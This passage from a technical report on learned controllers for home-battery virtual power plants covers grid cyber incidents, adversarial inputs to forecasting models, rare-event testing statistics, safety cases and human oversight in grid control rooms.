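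CERT Polska says the attackers' access put generation at risk of disruption, but that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the grid at the time. The same campaign reached a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, where security software blocked the attempt to destroy data.

The attackers did briefly stop the steam turbine and water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, but customers kept their heat and electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to a wind farm, from which the attackers crossed a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with such sites. Wind farms often use this kind of connection as a backup, so a link that protects against lost communications can also give an intruder another way in.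 CERT Polska recommends that a plant trust such a network no more than the internet unless it can verify the network's security.

The plant's staff at first blamed the shutdown on maintenance contractors and began repairs while the attackers were still in the network. An aggregator could easily make the same mistake with a fleet that stops responding, because a bad update, a network fault and an attack may look alike for the first hour.

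### The British battery platform

In July 2024, the owner of a home battery made by the British company GivEnergy found that weak cryptography in the company's online platform allowed administrator access. Culler and colleagues estimate that this exposed about 60,000 systems with roughly 200 MW of capacity. The owner's account on rya.nc describes a test on a demonstration account and data from the owner's own system, but no attempt to dispatch anyone else's battery. GivEnergy fixed the flaw within about a day of the owner's report.

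The event was a discovery, not an attack, and caused no known power disruption. But if the batteries could charge as fast as they discharge, switching them all between charging and discharging would change their combined output by 400 MW, half of what Queensland lost when the two Callide units tripped.

Other platforms have had comparable flaws. *Research unveils 17 new zero-days in EV Chargers*, from DIVD, a Dutch group that looks for security weaknesses, reports that the group's researchers gained access to millions of solar panels in 2024 through flaws in Enphase inverters. It warns that criminals could use such access to destabilise the grid. The effect would depend on how many devices were running, how fast their output changed and how much reserve was available. In another case from 2024, described by Culler and colleagues, intruders took over monitoring devices at Japanese solar plants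 and used them for bank fraud. Fixes for the flaws had been available for at least several months. The intruders did no direct damage to the plants.

GivEnergy's later history raises the longer-term risk that a vendor stops supporting its batteries. Munro (2026), in *GivEnergy enters administration, batteries expose home networks*, reports separate flaws that could expose a customer's home network or stop a battery from working. The company improved its instructions for new installations but gave no plan for older ones, and in April 2026 it entered administration, a British insolvency procedure. Association Executives' *UK Energy Storage Association issues GivEnergy administration guidance* reports that installed batteries should continue to work and that their local safety systems are unaffected. ESS News' *GivEnergy enters administration, UK Energy Storage Association issues guidance* (2026)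 reports that the app and portal are run by a separate company that is not in administration. If such a service closed, a fallback mode designed to run for a few hours might have to run for the rest of the battery's life.

### False inputs made to mislead a model

An intruder could also alter a learned model's inputs without changing its software. Small changes can be enough if they all push the output the same way. Suppose a forecast adds up 50 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1. Random errors of 0.01 in each input largely cancel and typically move the result by 0.007. If all 50 errors push in the same direction, they move it by 0.05, seven times as much. A test with random noise would therefore make the model look safer than it is.

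Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used the neural networks' internal weights to find the adversarial examples described earlier. An outside attacker would normally have to steal or approximate those weights, and would also need to alter the right measurements at the right time and get past the plausibility checks.

Studies of conventional controllers often assume powerful attackers too. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Defense Framework for DC Microgrids* (2025) simulates false data that grow without limit and then breaks a communication link. Its controller stays stable as long as the remaining links connect all the devices. This is a severe test of the control method, but such data would soon fail an ordinary range check, while a small, steady error might do less damage and last much longer.

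Someone who can change thousands of readings may well be able to send commands directly, as the flaw in the British platform would have allowed. Manipulated inputs are a more realistic concern where data come from outside the aggregator's control, such as from a weather feed or a customer's own meter. Money is also a more common motive than sabotage. For example, a customer who cools the house before an event to raise the baseline misleads the model without breaking into any system.

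### Limiting what a command can do

Since some bad commands will get through, Culler and colleagues recommend building limits on power and its rate of change into the inverter's firmware or a local controller. The action filters described earlier can run on the aggregator's server, where an intruder with administrator access might be able to switch them off, but a limit inside the device applies regardless of what the server sends.

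If every GivEnergy battery took at least ten minutes to go from full charging to full discharging, the 400 MW swing would happen no faster than 40 MW a minute, which would give operators time to respond. If the designer exempts emergency frequency services from the limit, the exemption should apply only when the device itself measures a frequency problem, so that a false command can't trigger it.

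Bounded authority also means giving each account only the permissions it needs. The account that dispatches batteries shouldn't be able to install firmware, since new firmware could remove the limits. A ramp limit wouldn't stop an intruder from slowly emptying the batteries on the evening before a storm, but a minimum charge level set in each battery would, if nobody could lower it remotely. Customers would then have to change their backup setting at the battery itself, and some would leave it at zero to avoid the trouble.

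## Testing for storms and rare events before deployment

On a stormy evening, the forecast, the action filter, the fallback modes and the limits inside each device may all have to work within the same hour. Before deployment, an aggregator needs to know how often that combination will fail. It can learn little about this from ordinary operation, because storms are rare and almost any controller works adequately on a mild evening.

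### How many trials are enough

Suppose a controller fails on any given evening with probability p, independently of other evenings. The chance of n evenings without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 evenings without a failure, or 82 years. A single failure in that time would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the aggregator would need roughly 47,000 evenings in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. Twenty years of records contain one twenty-year storm on average, with a 36% chance of containing none.

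Adding homes to a trial does not add independent tests of failures caused by weather. A trial with 3,000 homes on ten evenings produces 30,000 home-evenings, but all the homes share the same weather, so it provides only ten independent tests of these failures. If none occurs, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per evening is still 26%. If the developer fixes a fault and reruns the same scenarios, the results don't count as new evidence, because the developer may have tuned the new version to pass them. The count of failure-free tests has to restart with new scenarios.

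Testing storms separately helps with part of the problem. If severe storms arrive on one evening in 1,000, a controller that fails in 5% of them adds 1 in 20,000 to the overall failure rate. About 60 storm simulations without a failure would support that 5% figure. The developer must still show that failures on the other 999 evenings are rare, and limiting those to 1 in 20,000 as well takes another 60,000 trials without a failure. Most of these can be quick simulations of ordinary weather. The storm result depends on knowing how often storms occur and on simulating typical ones.

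### Replaying and inventing storms

The most realistic scenarios are past events. A developer could replay the afternoon of 22 January 2024 in Queensland by feeding the recorded weather, demand and faults into a simulator and letting the controller choose the commands. The replay would include combinations that a test designer might not think of, such as a cloud band that brought peak demand forward on a record-breaking day.

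A fair replay uses the forecasts that operators had at the time, whereas *R²Energy* uses reconstructed weather. The developer also has to scale up rooftop solar to today's capacity and remove the effects of the 280 MW air-conditioning programme that ran that evening. The training data must exclude the event, or the test may only show that the controller has learned that particular day.

Simulated scenarios can cover conditions that are missing from records of real events. In *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks*, Jacob, Poddar and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 outages on a simulated 123-bus network. For each outage, their program chose a centre from 25 locations, drew an area of random size around it and disconnected up to 30% of the lines inside. The damage is clustered, as it is after a real storm, but the scenarios do not include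 a simultaneous rise in demand or loss of communications.

Leaving out such links can make a disaster look almost impossible. Suppose five problems each occur on 5% of evenings. If they are independent, all five coincide about once in 8,800 years. Now suppose each problem still occurs on 5% of evenings overall, but one evening in 200 is stormy, and on stormy evenings each problem independently has a 50% chance of occurring. All five then coincide about once in 17 years, 500 times as often.

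Jhala, Arnold and colleagues (2026) write in *Microgrids R&D Strategic Plan*, a draft for the US Department of Energy, that generative AI could produce test scenarios with a wider range of faults, extreme weather and cyberattacks. But a model trained on twenty years of weather records learns only from the storms in those records. It may produce thousands of variations on one storm, and the number of scenarios would then overstate how much the test covers.

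### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Once there is a simulator with random weather and faults, the simplest way to estimate the failure probability θ is to run it n times and count failures. The relative standard error is

√((1 − θ) / (nθ)).

If the failure probability θ is 1 in 10,000, reducing the relative standard error of its estimate to 10% takes about a million runs, of which about 100 end in failure. If each run simulates one evening and takes a minute, that is nearly two years on one processor. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Iyanda and Arief, 2026) uses a stricter standard, an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, which takes about four million runs.

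Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If p(x) is the true probability density of scenario x and q(x) is the density the tester samples from, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 if the controller fails and 0 otherwise. A failure in a scenario that the tester drew 1,000 times too often counts as one thousandth of a failure. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) uses this estimator for line failures. It improves q in rounds, by running a batch of scenarios, keeping the worst and shifting q towards them.

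This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the controller fails when the temperature is more than 3.72 standard deviations above normal, a 1 in 10,000 event under a bell curve. If the tester samples from a bell curve of the same width centred on that threshold, about half the runs end in failure. Estimating the failure probability with a 10% relative standard error then takes about 420 runs instead of a million.

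But suppose the controller also fails on equally extreme cold nights, when every heat pump is running. The 420 runs cover only hot weather, so the estimate stays at about 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 2 in 10,000. The results would not reveal the mistake, because the standard error calculated from the runs would still be small.

*Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) describes two common ways that estimates of rare failures go wrong. The sample may contain no failures of an important kind, or a few heavily weighted scenarios may dominate the result. The proposed method starts with a list of every limit that could be broken. The program picks a limit in proportion to its probability of being broken, draws a scenario that breaks it, and counts how many limits, S, that scenario breaks. The estimate is the sum of the limits' individual probabilities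 multiplied by the average of 1/S, so a scenario that breaks three limits is not counted three times.

On a grid model with 5,772 limits and 326 random inputs, this method used 10,000 samples to estimate a probability below 10⁻²² with a relative standard error of about 0.24%. It relies on linear grid equations and normally distributed inputs, but a neural network's response to a storm is not linear. The estimate also applies only to the model, which leaves out floods and faulty software updates that are far more likely to make a real grid fail.

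Iyanda and Arief take a more cautious approach. They keep the ordinary random sample and train a classifier to predict outages from easily obtained information such as temperature and the demand forecast. The corrected estimate is Y − β(C − γ), where Y is the share of simulated days with an outage, C is the share of those simulated days on which the classifier predicts one, γ is the share on which it predicts one in a much larger set of days, and β sets the size of the correction. When the sample happens to contain too many dangerous days, C is above γ and the correction lowers the estimate.

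For very rare outages, the method removes a share of the variance that approaches recall (the share of outages that the classifier predicts) times precision (the share of its outage predictions that are right). The best practical classifier removed 60% to 64% of the variance, which cut the number of runs needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8. The gain is modest compared with importance sampling, but a poor classifier makes the method inefficient instead of hiding a whole class of failures.

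The classifier's training data mattered as much as its design. When trained on 10,000 ordinary days, none of them extreme, it removed 34% of the variance for outages with a probability of 1 in 1,000, 5% for those at 1 in 10,000, and none for rarer outages. When trained on 10,000 days chosen to include more heat and high forecasts, it remained useful for outages as rare as 1 in a million.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

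*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. These tasks call for different algorithms, and success at one doesn't imply success at another. A developer who wants to fix a controller may not need to estimate the probability of failure yet.

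Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ being a failure,

where each s is a state of the simulated system and each a is a disturbance. The search often uses reinforcement learning. For a virtual power plant, the algorithm would choose the clouds, faults and lost messages, earn a reward for making the controller fail and lose some of it for every unlikely disturbance. An early cloud with a probability of 1 in 20 followed by an independent feeder fault with a probability of 1 in 50 gives a path of 1 in 1,000. The search should prefer it to a server failure of 1 in 5,000 that has the same result.

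Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound applies to each failure path separately, not to the total probability of failure. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a million and 500 others are each half as likely, the total is about 250 in a million. The search may also miss the most likely path, in which case even the bound on single paths is wrong.

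*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that these searches tend to converge on a single failure. A developer can exclude failures the algorithm has already found so that it finds different ones, then use all the failures found to choose q for importance sampling. This would have helped with the cold nights in the earlier example.

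*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) includes a variant that searches for cases in which one system fails and another does not. The original application was aircraft collision avoidance, but the variant also suits a learned controller that is about to replace a simple one, because it targets the new failures that the replacement would introduce. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses adaptive search only during development and leaves final certification to tests based on written requirements. That division makes sense for grids too. A search that finds no failures may have been a poor search, whereas a fixed test at least shows which cases the controller passed.

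### A storm test in full

Consider again the fleet of 10,000 home batteries that normally delivers 38.25 MW. Its aggregator has promised 34.4 MW from 18:00 to 20:00 on a hot day, and a storm is approaching. In an illustrative test, a single severity number z drives all five stresses, so that they worsen together:

| Input | No storm (z = 0) | Worst storm (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rooftop solar | Follows the forecast | Halves within 30 minutes, an hour earlier than forecast |
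| Demand | Follows the forecast | 10% above the forecast until the storm arrives |
| Lines | All in service | Faults cut off 20% of homes from 17:30 |
| Communications | Normal | Another 15% of homes lose the internet from 17:40, and some of their last readings stay frozen on the server |
| Backup reserve | 20% of capacity | Half of the homes keep a full charge after a warning at 15:00 |

Each run adds random variation to these values, so two storms of equal severity differ in timing and location. The simulation continues until midnight, after power has returned, because the air conditioners and chargers in the affected streets all start at once when they are reconnected.

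The result depends on which homes the storm hits. If the outages, lost connections and full reserves overlap only by chance, the fleet can deliver 12.4 MW. If the storm stays within the half of the city that received the warning, the other half can still deliver 19.1 MW. The worst case is a storm that turns and hits the half without a warning. Half of the batteries are holding their charge for an outage that never reaches them, another 35% can't respond, and the fleet can deliver only 5.7 MW. Schedules stored in the batteries in advance would double that to 11.5 MW. A test that applied average losses to the whole fleet would miss these differences.

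No controller can deliver 34.4 MW in these conditions, so a sensible test doesn't demand it. The developer should write down the pass criteria before the first run, for example:

- No battery sells energy below its customer's backup reserve.
- Commands never cause a voltage or line violation that would not have occurred with the batteries idle.
- Every disconnected device enters its fallback mode within five minutes.
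- The fleet's commanded output changes by no more than 5 MW a minute.
- By 18:00 the aggregator has told its buyer how much it can still deliver, and in at least 95% of runs the fleet delivers 90% of that amount.

The first four allow no exceptions. If the controller meets all four in 300 random severe storms, the upper bound on its failure rate in such storms is 1%. The comparison with idle batteries matters because a storm alone can push a network outside its limits. It also shows when a test is too easy, as in PowerZooJax.

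The simpler controller used for comparison follows fixed rules. When the warning arrives, the controller raises the reserve in the warned area and cuts the promised output in proportion. During the event, it divides the remaining promised output equally among the batteries that still report, while disconnected batteries follow a stored schedule. Both controllers need the same action filter and device limits so that protection from the filter is not mistaken for a benefit of the learned controller.

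Running the learned controller and the existing rules on the same 300 storms makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the rules fail in 12 storms that the learned controller handles, and the learned controller fails in two that the rules handle. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The two new failures still need an explanation, since they may share a cause that is more common in reality than in the simulator.

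*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) applies this kind of ordering to a simulated home over the year 2024, with deliberately degraded forecasts. A controller had to charge the car as required every day and keep two other kinds of violation within set rates before its cost counted. Only two of the five controllers passed, the proposed learned one and a set of fixed rules. The learned controller cost NZ$3,266 a year against NZ$3,575 for the rules, a saving of 8.6%, and had 103 hours of discomfort against 329. Model predictive control failed the requirements, so a study that used it as the only comparison would not have shown that simple rules could pass.

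### Real equipment, live data and small releases

Simulations usually rely on the assumption that an inverter behaves as its manual describes. A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces the simulated inverter or controller with the real device and connects it to a grid simulation running in real time. In the simplest tests, the device and the simulation exchange only measurements and commands. In more demanding tests, an amplifier supplies the inverter with real power at the simulated voltage, so engineers can reproduce a fault and see whether the inverter disconnects.

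Such tests can reveal slow responses, misread commands, firmware that ignores an expiry time, and protection settings that differ from the documentation. They don't show how 10,000 devices behave together, and a pass applies only to the device model and firmware version tested. The grid model must also run in real time, so engineers have to simplify the network, possibly removing the interaction they want to test. Jhala and colleagues note that a detailed simulation of about 30 buses can have over 700 state variables, and that simulating a few seconds on a larger network may take hours.

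In shadow operation, the learned controller receives live data and calculates commands without sending them to the devices. This tests the real data feeds, including their gaps and frozen readings, and shows how often the action filter would have overridden the controller. Engineers can also see whether current conditions lie outside the training data.

The weakness of shadow operation is that the learned controller's decisions don't affect the real equipment. If the controller would have emptied a 10 kWh battery at 17:00 but the real battery stayed full, it may try to sell the same energy again at 18:00, and the log would then contain 20 kWh of sales from a 10 kWh battery. Engineers can track a simulated charge level, but this brings back some of the simulator error that live data were meant to remove. They also can't learn from shadow operation how customers would react to a warmer house.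 After a full year without a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 0.8% per evening, and that year may include only one or two storms.

A staged release then lets the learned controller run some real devices. The aggregator can randomly assign homes to the new or old controller, so that both groups have the same weather on the same evening. If delivery varies between homes with a standard deviation of 1 kW, about 1,600 homes in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 kW per home.

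The location of those homes also affects what the stage tests. If they are scattered across a city, they include many kinds of house and customer but hardly affect the voltage on any one street. Grouping them on a few streets tests the local network, but perhaps with only one type of cable. Neither arrangement shows what happens when the fleet is large enough to change the market price, so each expansion exposes the controller to conditions that the previous stage did not test.

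Expanding the fleet is safer after the controller has operated through specified conditions than after a set number of weeks. An aggregator might require ten dispatches above 35 °C and at least one real communications outage before doubling the fleet. Staff also need a quick way to switch back to the old controller. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) includes manual takeover among the features a new tool must have before control-room staff will accept it.

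### How learned controllers coped with unfamiliar conditions

Recent studies have covered parts of the storm test, mostly in simulation. In *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) trained battery controllers on 34-bus and 69-bus networks, then tested them without retraining after rewiring each network in six ways. Three of the four controllers used graph neural networks, which take the network's connections as input. The study compared the controllers with an optimiser that had perfect knowledge of future prices and demand.

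On the original networks, the controllers achieved 70% to 76% of the benchmark's savings with 34 buses and 53% to 59% with 69 buses. Most rewired layouts reduced these percentages only slightly, but one graph-network controller fell from 73% to about 55% on two versions of the smaller network, each with two changed connections. Testing a controller with a single line switched elsewhere may therefore not predict how it performs after several faults.

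Moving controllers to a different network reduced performance much more. Controllers trained on a 69-bus network achieved about 50% of the possible savings on a 34-bus network, and one of them made electricity more expensive than having no battery control. Controllers trained on the 34-bus network achieved about 30% of the possible savings on the 69-bus network. Voltage violations increased in both cases. The tests also gave the graph neural networks a correct map of the new network, which a utility may not have in the first minutes of a storm.

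The voltage results also depended on the training run. Gao and colleagues write that the graph networks consistently had fewer violations than an ordinary neural network, but their table for the original 69-bus network lists an average of 151 violations for one graph design and 77 for the ordinary network. One of the graph design's five training runs failed to converge, which may explain the difference. A developer would be unlikely to deploy the failed run, and averaging it with the other four obscures how well they performed.

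Jacob and colleagues tested a learned controller that responds to outages by opening and closing switches and disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. The controller was given information about the network's structure. On three sets of 100 new outages, it supplied an average of 68%, 71% and 73% of demand, compared with 64%, 68% and 69% for a learned controller without that information. Results varied widely between outages, with standard deviations of about 30 percentage points.

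The test outages were new to the controller, but they seem to come from the same scenario generator as the training set, so they don't test a different kind of storm. Jacob and colleagues also kept only test cases for which the power-flow calculation converged, which makes the comparison reproducible but may remove the most extreme cases. The study doesn't compare the controller with a conventional switching plan, so it can't show whether learning was worthwhile. *Outage Detection in Self-Healing Smart Grids Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tests its controller without retraining, on hand-designed outages in networks of 13, 34 and 123 buses. It accepts voltages of roughly 0.90 to 1.10 p.u., depending on the network, whereas Jacob and colleagues accept only 0.95 to 1.05, so a street at 0.92 could pass one test and fail the other.

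Small tests can make a controller look safer than the results justify. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tested a controller trained on a 14-bus grid for 20 episodes on an unfamiliar grid. The average episode lasted 190.2 steps, apparently out of 200, so at least one ended early. Even if only one did, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 22%. On a larger transmission grid, every version of the controller completed all 200 steps. The highest line loading averaged 87% of the rating for the full system and 88% for a version with neither the hierarchy nor the safety filter, so this test was too easy to show much benefit from either.

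Evidence on how AI controllers perform in unfamiliar weather comes mainly from heating and cooling. *ADAPT* (2026) reports that its controller used 7.3% less energy and caused 30.2% less discomfort than the strongest alternative in familiar conditions. It also reports that the controller was more robust than its competitors when moved between summer and winter or between Stockholm and Arizona. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) found that how well a controller transferred between cities depended strongly on the cities' climates.

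*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested a controller on simulated buildings with worse insulation than the one it was trained on. Temperatures typically fell outside the comfort range by only about 0.1 °C, but energy use rose in every case. An aggregator using such a controller could keep its customers comfortable but deliver a smaller reduction in demand than it had sold.

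None of these studies tests the same learned controller in both a simulated storm and a real one. Mulayim and colleagues list a Swiss trial from 2025 in which a controller trained in a simulator saved 26% to 32% of heating energy over 30 days in a real residential unit without reducing comfort. This shows that a controller trained in a simulator can work in a real building in ordinary weather. An earlier five-day trial in Tennessee reported cost savings of 11% to 21%, but these were calculated against a simulated baseline, so any error in the simulator also affects the reported savings.

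In their own work in the Indiana house, however, the RL method they had first planned to use proved unworkable, and they had to modify it substantially. The energy saving they then measured was so uncertain that it was consistent with a simulator's prediction of either 10% or 30%. Testing in a single house can therefore reveal practical problems quickly but provides little evidence about a simulator's accuracy.

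### Turning the results into a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For the example fleet, the main claim might be that the controller will cause a sudden loss of more than 10 MW on fewer than 1 evening in 10,000. The argument then divides the evenings into groups and adds up their contributions:

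total rate = Σ P(condition) × P(failure in that condition).

Simulation and shadow operation support the estimate for ordinary evenings. The storm test covers severe weather. Hardware tests support the assumption that devices obey expiry times and power limits. Adaptive search provides a list of failures and evidence that engineers fixed them. Proofs about a neural network can also contribute for the range of inputs they cover.

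The case should state the conditions it covers, such as temperatures up to 42 °C or outages affecting up to 20% of homes. Outside those conditions, the software should hand over to the simpler controller, provided that this controller has passed its own tests there. After a large increase in rooftop solar, new inverter firmware or a retrained model, somebody has to check which evidence still applies. Jhala and colleagues call for systematic testing that includes edge cases and faults, and write that a path to certification for AI in microgrids has not been defined yet.

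More simulation can't remove the uncertainty about the simulator itself. Suppose 300 clean runs support a failure rate of 1% in severe storms, but there is a 5% chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that hides a true rate of 50%. The expected rate is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%.

A million further clean runs would reduce the first term almost to zero, but the second would remain at 2.5%. After the first few hundred runs, spending a day comparing the simulator with a real street is probably more useful than spending another day simulating storms.

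Iyanda and Arief show that a model can fit the available records and still greatly underestimate the risk of rare overloads. They studied 11 electricity feeders in Surabaya, Indonesia, whose recorded reliability was between 97.4% and 98.3%. Both a bell curve for daily peak demand and their simulator, in which extreme days were more common, matched those figures. To limit overloads to one day in ten years, a planner using the bell curve would provide spare capacity of 3.46 standard deviations above average demand. According to the simulator, the feeders needed between 4.05 and 4.46, and the bell-curve design would overload three to seven times as often as intended.

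The records were not enough to determine which model was right, because overloads on about 2% of days provide little evidence about events a hundred times rarer. Iyanda and Arief acknowledge that the simulator's extremes are also an assumption. The simulator treats the feeders as independent, even though a storm would hit many of them together.

Learned simulators may add another error. Jhala and colleagues suggest using AI to approximate the slowest parts of a grid simulation. If the approximation is poor during faults, a controller trained on it may learn to rely on behaviour the real grid does not have, and tests on the same simulator will not reveal the problem. Engineers can reduce this risk by repeating the worst cases on a slower simulator without the learned parts, and by checking its predictions against voltages and response times measured during real dispatches.

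## What operators can see, decide and stop

A safety case can require software to hand over to simpler rules when it is outside the conditions it was tested in, but the software may fail to detect that it has left them. A person then has to notice and have the authority and time to intervene. In a VPP, that person could work for the aggregator, the local network company or the operator of the whole grid, and each sees a different part of the system.

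### Three control rooms

| Staff | What they see | What they can stop or change | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator | Charge, settings, connections and opt-outs of enrolled devices | A dispatch, or the controller that planned it | The load on a street's cable, and other aggregators' plans |
| Distribution control room | Substation flows, some street voltages, faults on local lines | Export limits, line switching, supply to a neighbourhood | What the aggregator has promised, and the state of the wider grid |
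| Bulk system operator | Transmission flows, large power stations, regional net demand | Use of reserve, power station output, emergency cuts | Which homes will respond, and how much rooftop solar is running |

In the United States, organisations called reliability coordinators have the final authority over the grid's stability, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The country has about 140 main and backup transmission control centres, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. Choi and colleagues write that these centres have a comprehensive view of the power system, while distribution and generation control rooms have a limited one.

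Grid operators see less of the system where many roofs have solar panels. AEMO's *Maintaining operational demand in South Australia on 14 March 2021* (2021) explains that the Australian operator has to estimate rooftop output and can't see many of the small generators and customers that switch on or off in response to prices.

AEMO has no direct control over rooftop panels either. To reduce their output in South Australia, it instructs ElectraNet, which runs the transmission lines, and ElectraNet instructs SA Power Networks, the local network company. SA Power Networks can switch off some large systems itself, and it contacts companies called relevant agents to disconnect others. Each handover takes time and adds a chance that someone will misunderstand the instruction.

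An aggregator's staff have the most direct control over devices, but others may have it too. Culler and colleagues note that software can control a car's charging through the vehicle, the charger or a smart electrical panel. If one company has paused charging through the car and another through the charger, cancelling one pause won't restart charging. Some VPPs send customers a message instead of a command, and a dispatcher can't take back a message people have already acted on.

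### Approving, supervising or setting limits

The strictest form of human oversight is to have a person approve every command before the software sends it. With 10,000 batteries and a new command every five minutes, that would mean 2.88 million approvals a day. A dispatcher who spent five seconds on each could handle 5,760 in an eight-hour shift, so the aggregator would need 500 shifts every day. A person can realistically approve the fleet's plan, such as how much to sell tomorrow evening, but not the individual commands.

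Under supervision, the software acts on its own and a person can interrupt it. The change in output before the interruption takes effect is

ramp rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the devices to stop).

Supervision is much more useful when the fleet already has a limit on how fast its output can change. Suppose a dispatcher needs three minutes to notice a wrong command, two to decide what to do and one to stop the devices. With a ramp limit of 5 MW a minute, the fleet's output can change by at most 30 MW in that time. Without a ramp limit, the fleet in the earlier examples could swing by 76.5 MW, from charging to discharging, before the dispatcher noticed anything.

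A person can also set the limits in advance, such as maximum power, ramp rate and minimum charge, and let the software act freely within them. This works however fast the software acts, but the person has to foresee the circumstances. A limit chosen for ordinary evenings may be too loose for a storm, or so tight that the fleet can't help when the grid needs it.

### Three seconds in Utah

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for most of the continent's grid, said in November 2024 that operators should have the final input on actions generated by AI. The tools that ERCOT describes fit this position because they give control-room staff information and recommendations to help them decide faster.

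It fits less well with Wattsmart, a home battery programme run by the Utah-based utility Rocky Mountain Power. Culler and colleagues write that the batteries help correct the grid's frequency in as little as three seconds, and that they responded to 153 events between October 2023 and November 2024. PLMA, an American load-management association, says the programme's control system reacts automatically within 50 seconds. The two figures may refer to different versions of the system or different parts of the response.

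Tesla's *How Utilities Are Deploying Powerwalls to Deliver Customer Resilience and Grid Services* reports a delay of 4 or 5 seconds between a new dispatch signal and the first sign of a response in the data from the company's batteries in New England. This is the vendor's own figure. Even 50 seconds would hardly give a dispatcher time to read an alert, check it against other data and approve the response.

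None of these accounts shows that a learned model triggers the Utah batteries. According to Canary Media's *In Utah, thousands of homes feed the grid stored solar power*, the utility controls the fleet with software licensed from the battery maker sonnen, and the fleet supplies frequency response in five-minute bursts. A fixed frequency threshold could trigger these bursts, so NERC's statement about AI may not apply to the programme. But replacing the threshold with a learned model would not give the operator any more time, so "final input" would have to mean choosing in advance what triggers a response, how much power the fleet may use and for how long. With about 11 events a month, staff could still review each one afterwards.

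The time available largely determines which role is possible:

| Decision | Time available | Practical role for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's promised delivery | Hours | Approve the plan |
| Emergency cut in rooftop solar | About 90 minutes, if the forecast is right | Approve and instruct |
| New battery plan every five minutes | Minutes | Supervise and interrupt |
| Frequency response from home batteries | Roughly 3 to 50 seconds | Set limits in advance |
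| Inverter disconnection during a fault | Often less than a second | Choose the settings in advance |

NERC's 2026 guidance covers fast changes in large computing loads rather than AI in control rooms, but operators face the same shortage of time in both cases. Its alert covers customers' loads that drop or oscillate within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026). The alert requires grid companies to address seven actions on subjects such as modelling, protection and control. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes a non-binding companion guideline that recommends clearer communication between operators and large customers, better monitoring and possible controls on rapid changes.

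### South Australia, 14 March 2021

An emergency cut in rooftop solar should leave enough time for a person to decide. The first time an AEMO instruction led to such a cut, most of that time had passed before AEMO issued the instruction.

The problem was too little demand. South Australia needed enough net demand to keep certain large generators running, because they help keep the grid stable. It also had to survive losing a large generator and some rooftop solar at the same time. When a single fault could separate the state from the rest of the eastern grid, AEMO required net demand of at least 400 MW.

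That condition applied in March 2021 because crews in Victoria were moving a major transmission line onto permanent towers to replace those a storm had brought down in January 2020. AEMO had approved the work on 12 March, when forecasts put minimum demand above 500 MW throughout. Reversing the work would have taken about two and a half days.

On the morning of 14 March, the forecasts became less comfortable. At 09:30 they showed net demand falling below 400 MW in the early afternoon. AEMO warned ElectraNet nine minutes later that it might have to act, and ElectraNet passed the warning to SA Power Networks at 12:00, more than two hours after that. By then the forecast had started to improve:

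| Time of forecast | Net demand forecast for 14:00 |
|---|---|
| 09:30 | 397 MW |
| 11:00 | 400 MW |
| 12:00 | 428 MW |
| 13:00 | 481 MW |
| 13:30 | 456 MW |
| Actual | 365 MW |

The forecast was 32 MW too high four and a half hours ahead and 116 MW too high one hour ahead. Cloud over Adelaide reduced solar output at about 13:00 and began to clear at about 13:30. The later forecasts were probably based on the cloud lasting longer. As in Queensland in January 2024, the warning weakened shortly before the problem occurred.

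AEMO's procedure was to issue an instruction if it forecast that net demand would fall below 400 MW within the next 90 minutes. The procedure had no trigger based on actual demand, because nobody had expected demand to fall below 400 MW and stay there without a forecast of it. At 13:43, demand fell below 400 MW without being forecast to, and it stayed there. At 14:00 it was 365 MW, but the latest forecast showed 406 MW at 14:30 and more than 470 MW by 15:00, so AEMO did not issue an instruction.

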